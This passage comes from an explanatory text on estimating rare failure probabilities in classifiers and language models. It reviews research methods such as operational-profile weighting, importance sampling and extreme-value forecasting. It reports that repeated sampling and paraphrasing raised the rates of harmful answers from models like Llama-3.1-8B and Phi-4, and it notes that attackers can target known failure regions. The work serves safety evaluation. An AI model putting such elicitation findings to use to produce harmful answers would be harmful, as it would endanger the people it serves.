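Zhao and colleagues combine local estimates like these with the operational profile. They find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and divide the input space into cells smaller than that, so each cell should have only one correct label. They estimate each cell's share of use from the density of recorded inputs, using the same bell-curve method as likelihood-based surprise. They then test random inputs in each cell and calculate the weighted sum from the start of this section.

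They tried this on three artificial datasets, whose inputs are points in a square, and on two image datasets:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average failure rate over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

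The weights raise the estimate in the main example, because the decision boundary runs through the most common inputs, but lower it by about two thirds on MNIST.

The estimated failure rates for the artificial data are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data is a random sample of the inputs seen in use. If the test set is too, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but their estimate for the sparse data is only about a tenth of that error rate. This is probably because, in cells that contain no data, they take the network's most common answer as correct, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as having no failures. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the network performs very badly, but a boundary search is most likely to find those cells.

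The paper's confidence bounds also look too tight. For the main example, it reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. That variance gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.0088. Either the calculation used the variance in place of the standard deviation, or the reported variances are really standard deviations.

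Photographs have far too many cells to test, so Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, estimate the profile in the latent space of an autoencoder. They test small regions around randomly chosen recorded images and weight each result by how common that kind of image is. As described, this seems to count frequency twice. If 90 of 100 recorded images are ordinary, with weight 0.9, and 10 are unusual, with weight 0.1, a random draw already picks an ordinary image 90% of the time. The weights then reduce the unusual images' influence from 10% to about 1%, so their failures contribute far less to the estimate than they should. A plain average over the chosen regions would avoid the double counting.

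### Rare outputs of language models

A company that answers a billion prompts a day will see a one-in-a-million failure about a thousand times a day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested how well such small probabilities can be estimated. Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code. They compared methods for estimating how often a model would output a given token (a word or piece of a word) next. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

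"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method for estimating how often a model outputs a rare target token. Importance sampling looks for texts that produce the token, either by changing each position independently or by accounting for how tokens interact. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such a text. One version splits the model's internal activations for each text into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different texts, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the top score.

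They scored each estimate by $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, so a perfect estimate scores 0.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
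| Importance sampling, interacting tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but they were still not good. A method would score about 1.5 if its estimates were all four times too low or all eleven times too high. Importance sampling also has the missed-region problem, because it returns zero when it finds no text that produces the token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that even these scores overstated how accurate the methods would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers for other tokens, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations of the same models. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombined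 activations gave estimates that were too high. Splitting was the most accurate overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Splitting ranked first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombined activations ranked first when underestimates counted much more. A safety assessor would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate. Splitting also depends on a fitted model of the activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit.

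Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from a small set of prompts. They measure the probability $P$ that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten worst prompts. The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, in which $-\ln P$ for the worst prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if it halves each time:

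| Prompts | $-\ln P$ for the worst prompt | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all set sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

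The average error across all set sizes was a factor of about 50, so if 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a language model gives any harmful answer, as judged by another model. They sample answers from a modified version of the language model that misbehaves more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

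A single answer can be misleading. In plain sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording also made a large difference. For one request to Phi-4, an ordinary paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. Keeping all versions of a request in the same group would be a harder test. Every request in this experiment was harmful, so the results don't measure how often the model gives harmful answers in everyday use.

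### Where the operational distribution comes from

A system's own logs are the best source for the profile, and the logged inputs don't need labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the profile before release from simulations, expert adjustments and records from earlier applications, then updating it while the system runs and watching for sudden changes.

An ordinary test set is a poor substitute for a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that its creators usually choose the classes and the number of images in each, then collect whatever is easy to find. A larger set collected the same way has the same bias. They give one case where a random sample is realistic, using every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year. That sample represents only that hospital, and only if its X-rays don't change much from year to year.

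If the profile puts 1% of uses in the wrong regions, the estimated failure rate can be wrong by up to one percentage point. A claim of one failure in a million therefore needs a profile that is almost perfect wherever the system is likely to fail.

For a region that a boundary search has found, the tester can at least put an upper bound on the error. If none of 100,000 logged inputs falls in the region, the rule of three puts the region's share of use below 0.003%. Even with an 80% failure rate, the region would add less than 0.0024 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The thin 5s from the start of this section would have to make up one in 400 inputs in use before they mattered as much as the blurred digits.

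That calculation no longer holds once someone wants to cause failures. An attacker who learns about the thin 5s can submit only those, making the classifier fail 80% of the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation because they assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts.
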